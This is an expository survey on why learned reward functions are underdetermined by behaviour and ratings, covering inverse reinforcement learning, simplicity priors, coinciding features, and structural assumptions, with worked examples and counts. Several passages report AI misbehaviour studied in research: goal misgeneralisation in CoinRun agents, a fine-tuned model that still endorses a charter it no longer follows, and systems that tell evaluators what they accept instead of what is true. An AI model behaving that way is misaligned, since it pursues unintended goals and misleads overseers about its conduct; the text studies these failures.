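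Two kinds of data can also complement each other. Choices between gambles show which result of a search is better, but not the scale of the reward. If the observer knows how error-prone the person is, behaviour with graded errors reveals the scale but not which result is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining sources like these always leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone.

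Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study situations that vary continuously, such as the position of a robot's arm, and rewards that depend on the situation and the action but not on the action's result. They prove that behaviour with graded errors identifies such a reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the chooser never reaches. A chooser who makes graded errors eventually tries every action, so the only situations never reached are those that cannot be reached from the start. More data reduces uncertainty about the rest of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and different weights always lead to different behaviour, their bound on the squared error in the weights roughly halves when the number of demonstrations doubles.

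A person who never makes mistakes leaves more situations unseen, because they avoid many that they could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those situations can vary greatly, but it cannot be so high that a detour into them would have been worthwhile.

### Using the reward in a new setting

If a system uses the learned reward in the setting where the person acted, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data on behaviour with graded errors, the learned reward correctly ranks every possible way of acting. Error-free behaviour guarantees only that the learned reward ranks the best way of acting first. The rest of the ranking can be wrong, which is a problem for a system that fails to find the best option and settles for another.

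The guarantee no longer holds when the setting changes. In the article example, R and R′ agree at γ = 0.9. If a developer puts R′ into a more patient system with γ = 0.99, adding a source and keeping it totals 19 − 99 = −80, while never adding one totals 0. Under R, adding and keeping the source would have totaled 100. With R′, the system leaves the article without a source, and it would remove a source that was already there.

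A small change in the discount factor γ can reverse the decision. If Φ is 1,000 for an article with a source, any γ above 0.901 does so. Skalse and Abate prove that small changes can matter this much in general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and even a slight change in the discount factor can put the learned reward at distance 1 from the true one, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

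Two rewards that favor the same choices can also come to favor different ones when the results of actions change. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each successful search, another gives 1 point for each failed search, and both subtract 0.3 points per search. With the old tool, the system should search under both rewards. A better tool now finds a source 90% of the time. Before the subtraction, a search is now worth 0.9 points on average under the first reward, so the system should still search. Under the second, it is worth only 0.1, so the system should not.

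These are worst cases, and a learning program might happen to find a reward that carries over well, but nothing in the data favours such a reward. Economists deal with the problem by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every situation. Kang gives the example of Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, which takes the cost of a new engine as known. In the article example, it would be enough to assume that leaving an article without a source and removing a source are both worth 0. R fits this assumption, but it rules out R′, which gives −20 for removing a source. If the assumed values are wrong, the recovered reward still explains the behaviour in the old setting but may fail in a new one.

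Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method, is designed to learn from data which part of a score is reward and which is potential. Kang shows that this can work under four conditions: the reward depends only on the situation, every action has a predictable effect, the data cover a well-connected set of situations, and training reaches an exact optimum. If any condition fails, the split between reward and potential is ambiguous again.

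### Unknown rationality

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how people turn a reward into action, apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

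Suppose somebody picks the accurate reply whenever one reply is accurate and the other isn't, and otherwise calls a tie. At least three kinds of chooser would do this:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the better reply | Good if accurate |
| Picks the worse reply | Good if inaccurate |
| Picks the accurate reply by fixed habit, whatever the reward | Any of the 256 |

If we assume the person is rational, a complete set of comparisons leaves only one possible reward function. If the person might also be anti-rational, it leaves two, which are exact opposites. If the person might also be choosing out of fixed habit, all 256 reward functions fit the record again, including "always good", which gives the person no reason to prefer anything.

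Armstrong and Mindermann show that more data doesn't narrow down the reward. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. They also draw on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues about the shortfall between what a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the system does, some reward makes this shortfall at least half the largest possible, and no observation of the person can rule out that reward.

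In a shorter version of the argument, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another. The switch might be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants. It might free the agent from a tiresome social obligation, so it can do what it wants. Or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. Each explanation implies a different reward, but all three fit the same behaviour.

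Examining how a chooser makes decisions may help distinguish rewards that fit the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that beats almost anything Bob could hold. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge his hand by his confidence. Both explain the call, although the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could check whether it uses her cards or Bob's confidence, but only if we knew which parts of it represented each.

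### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the choices would not select the true pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

A program that describes the true planner and the true reward needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour, since it just applies one to the other. A program that describes the behaviour needs only a short addition to produce the pair with a fixed habit and a constant reward. So, if "length" means the length of the shortest program,

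length(habit pair) ≤ length(behaviour) + c₁ ≤ length(true pair) + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The habit pair is therefore about as simple as any pair that fits. The same goes for a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

The true pair is probably considerably longer, because it must separate wants from biases in every decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody can write down the true pair and measure its length.

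The proof about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

The result holds only for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly. Program length depends on the language, and in a contrived one the true pair could be the shortest of all. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's version to machine-learning researchers, notes that the proof is specific to this measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the ones they use in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann do extend it to measures that include running time. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes fixed habits with constant rewards. That rule still allows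 the reversed pair, since changing signs doesn't affect the complexity of either part.

### What people assume about one another

One might object that people work out what others want all the time and often agree, which should be impossible if the argument is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. One is that people mostly try to get what they want, which is enough to exclude the anti-rational chooser. Without this seemingly obvious assumption, even a perfect record of behaviour is compatible with both a reward and its opposite.

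The difficult cases are less extreme. Suppose a rater keeps approving the Sydney reply with its invented citation. The rater may care about citations and not accuracy, or may care about accuracy and take the citation as proof of it. An assistant should send false replies with citations in the first case and correct replies in the second. Most people would guess the second, because they know that citations can mislead and doubt that anyone wants to be misinformed. The approvals support both explanations equally.

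It is unclear how widely people share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system could learn normative assumptions from what people say about one another's wants and mistakes, but its designers would still have to make the normative assumption that those statements are a good guide to what people want.

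### Answers with errors

Suppose a rater gives each answer with a known 10% chance of error, independent of the other answers. If a profile is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, one answer carries

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

compared with 1 bit for an answer that is certainly right.

When the rater calls a 111 reply good, the odds of any reward that makes 111 good against any reward that makes it bad rise ninefold. If all 256 rewards started out equally probable, the 128 that agree with the answer now have 90% of the probability. A second "good" for 111 raises their odds to 81 to 1. All 256 rewards remain possible however many answers the rater gives.

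Repeating a question now helps. If the observer asks about each of the eight profiles several times and goes with the majority, the chance of getting everything right rises as follows:

| Answers per profile | Total answers | One profile right | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 90% | 43% |
| 3 | 24 | 97.2% | 80% |
| 5 | 40 | 99.1% | 93% |
| 7 | 56 | 99.7% | 98% |

Better-chosen questions can reduce the number of answers needed, but only to a point. Identifying one of 256 equally probable rewards takes 8 bits, so at 0.53 bits per answer, approaching certainty takes at least about 15 answers. Christiano and colleagues assume less noise, with raters answering at random 10% of the time. A random answer is right half the time, so the error rate is 5%. Each answer then carries 0.71 bits and shifts the odds 19 to 1.

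A person's errors can reveal how far apart the scores are, which perfect choices can hide. Suppose three replies score 0, 1 and 3 under one reward and 0, 2 and 3 under another. Someone who never makes mistakes ranks them the same way under both. But if the assistant can either send the middle reply or take a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst, the gamble is worth 1.5, so it should gamble under the first reward and send the middle reply under the second. With graded errors, which become rarer as the gap between scores grows, a person picks the middle reply over the worst one 73% of the time under the first reward and 88% of the time under the second. Enough repeated choices therefore distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the errors. If the person errs 10% of the time whatever the gap, the percentages are the same under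 both rewards.

The observer also has to make an assumption about why choices vary. Economists usually say that the person responds to passing influences that nobody recorded, while machine-learning researchers often model the person as getting some reward for varying the choice. Kang proves that, under suitable settings, the two explanations give the same probabilities for every sequence of actions.

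Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes a person makes graded errors can still find the best way of acting if the person errs in some other pattern, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all ways of acting correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how error-prone the person is. An observer who assumes no errors at all has no such tolerance for mistaken assumptions.

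The raters who trust citations fall outside that margin, because their most common answer is wrong. Suppose all raters care only about accuracy, but 60% call the Sydney reply good because they trust its citations. With 101 raters, there is a 98% chance that the majority is wrong. If 61 call the reply good and 40 call it bad, an observer who assumes that each rater errs independently 10% of the time will calculate odds of 9^21, or about 10^20, to 1 that it is good.

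## When the features are not independent

There are 256 rewards only if a reply can combine accuracy, politeness and sources in any way, but features often depend on one another. If some combinations cannot occur, there are fewer rewards to tell apart. If they can occur but never appear in the record, there are still 256 rewards, and the record rules out fewer of them.

### Combinations that cannot occur

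A profile is *realisable* if some possible outcome has it. Two rewards that differ only on profiles that no outcome can have will agree about everything that could ever happen, so we can count them as one. With r realisable profiles there are

2^r

Boolean rewards, and direct judgements of k different profiles leave 2^(r − k) candidates. Independent features are the special case r = 2^n.

Suppose the three features are "accurate", "cites a source" and "cites a book". A reply that cites a book also cites a source, so the two profiles with a book but no source, one accurate and one inaccurate, cannot occur. Six of the eight profiles remain, which gives 2^6 = 64 rewards. The original 256 rewards fall into 64 groups of four, and the rewards in each group assign the same value to every reply that somebody could write.

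One implication like this removes a quarter of the profiles, however many features there are. Other dependencies remove far more. If the features are "in English", "in French" and so on for n languages, and every reply is in exactly one of them, there are only n profiles and 2^n rewards, each of which amounts to a list of acceptable languages. (If a reply can also be in none of the languages, there is one more profile and twice as many rewards.) If the features are instead n length thresholds, such as "over 100 words" and "over 200 words", a reply that passes one threshold also passes all the lower ones. Its profile depends only on how many it passes, from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 profiles and 2^(n+1) rewards.

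| Relation among the features | Profiles | Rewards, n = 3 | Rewards, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2^n | 256 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| One feature implies another | ¾ × 2^n | 64 | about 1.6 × 10^231 |
| A chain of thresholds | n + 1 | 16 | 2,048 |
| Exactly one feature holds | n | 8 | 1,024 |

An observer needs one direct judgement for each realisable profile to settle every label, which comes to 11 judgements for ten length thresholds and 1,024 for ten independent features.

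A feature that the others determine adds no profiles. Adding "both accurate and polite" to a list of accuracy, politeness and sources gives four features but still only eight profiles. The double exponential comes from the number of profiles, so a long list of features does not by itself mean that many reward functions remain open.

A record looks the same whether a missing profile is impossible or just hasn't come up yet, so it is easy to be wrong about which profiles are realisable. Suppose an observer has read a million replies, and the accurate ones always cited a source while the inaccurate ones never did. The observer might treat accuracy and sources as a single feature. There would then be two profiles and four rewards, and two judgements would leave a single candidate. But an accurate reply without a source is possible, so the observer would be wrong to conclude that only one reward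 remains.

### Features that always occur together

Treat accuracy and sources as separate features again, and leave politeness aside. In the earlier record, the raters called replies with both features good and replies with neither bad. Four of the 16 rewards on these two features fit:

| Candidate | Both | Neither | Accurate, no source | Source, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good if accurate | good | bad | good | bad |
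| Good if it cites a source | good | bad | bad | good |
| Good if accurate and sourced (AND) | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Good if accurate or sourced (OR) | good | bad | good | good |

A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, because it only repeats judgements of the same two profiles. If m features always coincide, only two of the 2^m profiles ever appear, and the number of candidates that survive is

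2^(2^m − 2)

which is 4 for two features, 64 for three and 16,384 for four.

In practice, two features are more likely to coincide almost always than always. Suppose one reply in a thousand is accurate but unsourced, or sourced but inaccurate. A random sample of a thousand replies then has a 37% chance of including no such exception, and a sample of three thousand has a 5% chance. One exception halves the number of candidates. For instance, if raters approve of an accurate reply without a source, "good if accurate" and OR remain. But if raters make mistakes 10% of the time, that approval shifts the odds by only a factor of nine, and the observer might dismiss it as an error.

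Real preference data contain many overlapping features. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that the options in an observed choice can differ on thousands of features at once, so the choice alone is little evidence of which difference mattered. The preferred reply may be more accurate and also longer, more formal and better laid out. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives, and connects this to reward models' tendency to learn shortcuts. One such shortcut may be favoring familiar writing styles. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs that reward models respond to the style of particular language models, perhaps because those models wrote many of the replies in the preference data.

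### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what a language model concludes about a person when a moral value and a superficial trait coincide, so that both explain the person's choices equally well.

In one example, a user repeatedly chooses between AI legal assistants, always picking one that avoids doing harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives updates only when necessary. In the test question, the language model has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but gives updates only when necessary, or one that corrects past errors and gives frequent updates.

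The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and keeping faith, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. It also uses 20 pairs of opposite traits, such as formal and informal address. GPT-4o generated candidate traits, and Ashkinaze and colleagues kept those that crowdworkers rated as shallow, widely applicable and with neither side clearly better. They placed the choices in eight settings, including healthcare, finance and education.

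Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 past choices (the results give the smallest set as 4) and one test question. The nine models were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, all from 2024 or the first four months of 2025. Together they gave about 105,000 usable answers.

| Condition | Share of answers that followed the value |
|---|---|
| All models, standard prompt | 0.30 |
| Smallest set of past choices | 0.31 |
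| 20 past choices | 0.30 |
| 40 past choices | 0.30 |
| Told to go by the user's underlying values | 0.33 |
| Told to reason step by step first | 0.25 |

Every model followed the value less than half the time, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In three of the five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often than the larger one. Extra examples made practically no difference, as the count predicts, since they all repeat the same coincidence. Written reasoning (chain-of-thought) may have made things worse because the models' explanations often mentioned the surface traits.

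The test separates only two of the four candidate rules, the value rule and the trait rule. Suppose we read each past choice as showing that the chosen option was good and the rejected one bad. The value rule then favours one of the test options and the trait rule favours the other. Both options are bad under AND and good under OR, so these two rules give a tie. If every answer came from one of the four rules, and models broke ties at random, a score of 0.30 could mean that 30% of answers followed the value rule and 70% the trait rule, or that none followed the value rule, 60% followed AND or OR, and 40% followed the trait rule. Either way, the trait rule is more common than the value rule, because ties alone would give 0.50.

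It is less clear that following the trait is a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value is not always reasonable, since values are harder to see in a choice than surface traits and do not always guide what people choose. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. They confirmed that people could recognise the values in the options, but did not measure what people would predict on the ambiguous test. A person who had watched somebody choose frequent updates forty times might well predict frequent updates again.

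Models still scored only 0.33 when the prompt told them to go by underlying values, which is stronger evidence of a problem because that prompt removed this ambiguity. When told which value a user preferred, they picked the matching option 95% of the time, so their difficulty seems to be in working out from the choices which value is involved.

The newest of these models is about 20 months old, and no one seems to have published a rerun on current ones, so the scores may be out of date. The four candidates would still fit the examples no matter how capable the model was.

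### Goal misgeneralisation

The same ambiguity had already appeared in reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every level.

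Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The coin had also always been next to a wall, so "move to the wall" was another possible goal, but further experiments supported "move right" instead.

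A high score can hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The small difference could be due to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

CoinRun also shows that what counts as realisable depends on which situations we include. In the training game, the coin could only be at the end of the level. Counting only that game's profiles would have given two profiles and, after training, one candidate, but the other candidates mattered once the game changed.

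A little variety in training can be enough to break the coincidence. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level. But trained agents, unlike an ideal observer, don't always discard a rule after an exception. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. It kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese was elsewhere near it, until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

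In a further test, the two features were colour and shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. Its agents learned to reach one coloured shape in a maze, then had to choose between two objects with other combinations of colour and shape. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Training rewards cannot explain the difference between the two results, because colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in both experiments.

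### One record, different conclusions

When several reward functions fit the same data, two systems trained on it can learn different ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting state and the mazes it sees. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. In a separate set of 512 agents, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

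The choice can even change during a single model's training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed language models a few arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by "68 − 60". Doing the arithmetic gives 8, while continuing the pattern gives 4. One model, OLMo3-32B, was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion words and word fragments of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary tests stayed stable.

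In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately made two motives coincide. A language model had to choose which ship to send on a trading run, either to maximise profit or to follow a charter of rules. They first trained copies of the model on documents that described one motive or the other, then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same ship. On new cases where the two motives led to different ships, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on documents about profit maximised profit 92% of the time.

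The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that separated the two motives and favoured the motive each copy had not read about. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximised profit 46% of the time. A few informative examples had more effect than a large amount of earlier reading. Asking the model would not have revealed the change, since the first copy still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

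### Coincidences in what raters can see

Some features coincide because of how the feedback works. Raters can reward a reply only for seeming accurate to them. As long as they judge correctly, the features "accurate" and "raters judge it accurate" have the same value for every reply. The two features differ only on replies that mislead the raters, and the raters' feedback is least useful on those replies.

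*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about this problem for systems trained to report their beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things their developers cannot observe. One example is a system that reads weather measurements and answers questions about sunshine, which none of the instruments record. The result is that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. A system that predicts what the evaluators would accept can do equally well in training. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a system.

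Raters can also mistake one profile for another. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. They propose crediting such an approval to what the rater believed had happened. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and approves the Sydney reply is then treated as having approved a polite, accurate reply with a source (111). The approval no longer counts in favour of false replies with citations, but the observer has to know what the rater believed.

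### Features missing from the list

So far, the observer has known which features might matter but lacked the right examples. The observer's list of features may also be incomplete. Adding an independent feature squares the number of reward functions, as before. If the new feature depends on the old ones, the number of profiles goes from r to between r and 2r, so the number of reward functions is at most squared.

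An omitted feature can sometimes be detected. Suppose the raters dislike long replies, but length isn't on the observer's list. They approve a short 111 reply and reject a long 111 reply. No Boolean reward on the three listed features fits both judgements, so no candidates remain. Either a rater made a mistake or the list is missing a feature. The observer can find out which by showing the raters the same two replies repeatedly. Their answers should vary if they were careless, but if length matters to them, they will approve the short reply and reject the long one every time.

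If every reply in the record is short, the record contains no contradiction to notice. The same is true if an omitted feature always coincides with a listed one, but the listed feature then gets credit for the omitted one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes both situations among the suspected causes of wrong rewards: irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the reward, and relevant features that the learner cannot fully observe.

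An experiment by Baines and colleagues gives an idea of how a trained model handles considerations that never affect the right answers in its training examples. The fine-tuning examples all followed a charter of seven rules, but a model could get every one right by using only five of them. A model that had read nothing about the charter complied with the other two rules in 19% of the relevant test cases, while one that had read documents about all seven complied in 53%. Much of the improvement disappeared when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that demonstrated these two rules with ones that only described them.

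### Grue and the choice of description

Even when two lists of features distinguish exactly the same outcomes, they can make different candidates look simple. Goodman's "grue" (green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then) sounds like a contrived combination of colour and date. But a person who grew up with "grue" could define "green" in the same way: among green and blue things, something is green if it is both grue and examined before the date, or neither.

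The two rules for replies work the same way. A reply is "in step" if it is both accurate and sourced, or neither. Every reply in the record is in step. Like "matched" in the earlier example, "in step" can replace either original feature, and the resulting pair still distinguishes the same four profiles.

| Features on the list | "Good if accurate" mentions | "Good if it cites a source" mentions |
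|---|---|---|
| Accurate, cites a source | one feature | one feature |
| Accurate, in step | one feature | two features |
| Cites a source, in step | two features | one feature |

An observer who prefers rules with fewer features is undecided under the first list, picks accuracy under the second and picks sources under the third, although the replies and the raters' judgements are the same each time.

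Relabelling cannot make every rule simple. An independent yes/no feature is true of exactly half the profiles, so AND, which is true of a quarter of them, always takes at least two independent features to state. But of the 256 rewards on three features, 70 make exactly four of the eight profiles good, and each of these is a single feature in some list of three independent features that distinguishes the same replies. One example is the rule that a reply is good if it has an odd number of the three features. If we allow lists of dependent features, any reward can be a single feature. Lang and Forré mention the extreme case, a list whose only feature is "goodness", which fits any reward perfectly but doesn't help us find out what the reward is.

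Goodman's answer was that we prefer "green" because people have long used the word to make successful predictions. That may explain which descriptions people choose, but a machine can have different ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line in either grid. Given a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relied on red could not detect the line that way and went for the gem. One that relied on green could detect both and often went for the line. If we describe the images by colour and shape, these agents seem to differ in whether they respond to shape. The main difference in terms of the grids is which one they learned to use. This is only a partial explanation, since one of these preferences accounted for just over half of the variation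 in a related one.

### When nobody knows the right features

Lang and Forré note that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use to judge what an AI system does. An observer's list can allow impossible profiles, which makes the count too high, or omit features, which makes it too low.

The obvious precaution is to list every feature that might matter. Lang and Forré model a reward as the sum of the features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the person cares about that feature. They show that the learner's list can differ from the person's, provided that the learner can translate its features into the person's by weighted sums, in a way that agrees with what the person believes about each observation. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might be rich enough to supply such a list, but they have not tested this.

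Even a suitable list of features is not enough if the record lacks variety. Suppose accuracy and sources always appear together, and a reply with both is worth 10 points more than a reply with neither. The observer learns only that the weights on accuracy and sources add up to 10. The weights could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or even 15 and −5, which would mean the person dislikes sources. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations people believe they are judging.

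People can also help by saying which features matter. *Masked IRL* (2025) combined demonstrations with instructions in ordinary language, some of which were too vague to identify the preference. On preferences absent from the training data, the method given clarified instructions had an average win rate 21.4% higher than a simpler method given vague instructions.

A longer list also needs more data. Adding ten independent features to accuracy, politeness and sources raises the number of profiles from eight to 8,192. Eight judgements are enough to label every profile on the short list, but with the longer list they leave 2^8,184 candidate reward functions. The longer list is more likely to include the right reward, but an observer could not identify it from any realistic record without also assuming something about how the features combine.

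## How assumptions about preference structure shrink the count

A *structural assumption* restricts how features may combine in a reward. An observer might assume that each feature adds a fixed number of points, or that an extra good feature never makes a reply worse. Assumptions like these exclude most of the 2^(2^n) Boolean rewards before anyone judges a reply. They also let a judgement of one profile count as evidence about others, which never happens when all Boolean rewards have equal weight.

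### Restricted classes of rewards

A common assumption is that the reward is a *weighted sum with a cut-off*. Each feature has a weight, which can be negative, and a reply is good if the weights of its features add up to at least some fixed number. Suppose accuracy has weight 2, politeness and sources have weight 1 each, and the cut-off is 2. Every accurate reply is then good, and an inaccurate one is good only if it is polite and has a source. There are infinitely many ways to set the weights and the cut-off, but they produce only 104 different rewards on three features.

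A weighted sum of features with a cut-off can't produce, for example, the reward "good if matched", where a reply is matched if it is both accurate and polite, or neither. The totals for both features and for neither would have to reach the cut-off, while the totals for accuracy alone and politeness alone fell short of it. The first two totals would then add up to more than the last two, but the two sums must be equal because each includes both features' weights once.

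A reward is *monotone* if adding a feature never turns a good reply into a bad one. There are 20 monotone rewards on three features, including "always good" and "always bad". The counts for different numbers of features are the Dedekind numbers, and mathematicians know their exact values only up to nine features. All 20 rewards on three features are also weighted sums with a cut-off, but some monotone rewards on four features are not. With brevity as the fourth feature, "good if accurate and polite, or sourced and short" is monotone, but no weights produce it, for the same reason that none produce "matched".

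A reward can also depend only on how many features a reply has, as when a reviewer ticks boxes and counts the ticks. With n features, the count runs from 0 to n, and each count can be good or bad, so there are 2^(n+1) such rewards, or 16 for three features. These include the odd-number rule, so a small class can still contain rewards that aren't sensible.

A *conjunction* is a list of requirements that a good reply has to meet, such as "accurate and polite". For each feature, the list can require that it be present, require that it be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3^n lists for n features. Adding the rule that every reply is bad brings the total to 28 for three features.

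Finally, the observer can assume that only a few features matter, without assuming how they combine. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k features out of n, and 2^(2^k) rewards on each choice, so the number of rewards that depend on k features or fewer is at most

C(n,k) × 2^(2^k)

If at most three of ten features matter, this comes to 120 × 256 = 30,720, instead of 1.8 × 10^308. (The exact number is 26,632, because the product counts "good if accurate" again for every group of three that includes accuracy.)

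The table applies each assumption to the earlier record, in which raters called 111 and 101 replies good and 010 and 000 replies bad. The last two columns show how many of the remaining candidates rate the Canberra reply (110) above the Sydney reply (011) and how many rate it below.

| Assumption | Rewards on three features | Fit the record | Favour Canberra | Favour Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
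| None | 256 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted sum with a cut-off | 104 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| At most two features matter | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunction | 28 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monotone | 20 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the number of features matters | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller class doesn't always leave fewer candidates. Monotone rewards are fewer than conjunctions, but three times as many of them fit this record. The weighted-sum assumption excludes 152 of the 256 rewards, but only 2 of the 16 that fit the record. Both judge polite and impolite replies by different rules. One of them makes a polite reply good if it is accurate and an impolite reply good if it has a source.

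None of the assumptions determines which of the two replies the assistant should send. Accuracy and sources always coincide in the record, so swapping them leaves the record unchanged. The swap also leaves each class unchanged, so every candidate that favours the Canberra reply has a partner that favours the Sydney reply. An assumption can break the tie only if it treats the two features differently. For instance, if the observer assumes a weighted sum in which accuracy has more weight than sources, no candidate favours the Sydney reply.

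The last assumption in the table leaves only one candidate, "good if at least two features are present", which rates both replies as good. If the raters care only about accuracy, an observer who makes this assumption will be certain of the wrong reward function.

All of these classes depend on the list of features. If "matched" replaces "polite", there are still 104 weighted sums with a cut-off, but they now include "good if matched" instead of "good if polite".

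### Rankings that come from adding weights

Assuming feature weights restricts rankings much more than it restricts Boolean rewards. Only 96 of the 40,320 strict rankings of eight profiles come from adding up feature weights.

To see why, suppose that all three weights are positive, that accuracy has the largest and that politeness has the smallest. This settles almost the whole ranking. From worst to best, it starts with 000, 010 and 001 and ends with 110, 101 and 111. The only open question is the order of 100 and 011 in the middle, which depends on whether accuracy weighs more than politeness and sources together. With weights of 4 for accuracy, 2 for sources and 1 for politeness, it does. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, it doesn't. That makes two rankings. Three weights can come in 3! = 6 orders of size, and there are 2^3 = 8 ways to make each one positive or negative, so the total is

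6 × 8 × 2 = 96

Seven comparisons are always enough to find the right ranking. Three show whether each feature makes a reply better or worse, at most three more put the weights in order of size, and one shows whether the largest weight is greater than the other two combined. Without the assumption, the worst case takes at least 16 comparisons. Fewer are needed with it because each comparison settles several others. For example, a person who prefers 110 to 010 must also prefer 101 to 001, since both preferences depend only on the weight of accuracy.

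With four features, 5,376 rankings come from weights, out of about 2.1 × 10^13.

### How many examples are enough

The size of a class can be turned into a number of examples. Suppose the record is a random sample of replies with error-free judgements, and the right reward belongs to the class. A standard result says that the following number of judgements is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

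Here m is the number of judged replies, |H| is the number of rewards in the class H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The observer chooses ε (epsilon), the share of future replies that a candidate may get wrong, and δ (delta), the acceptable risk that the sample is misleading. With ε = δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every remaining candidate is right about at least 95% of replies.

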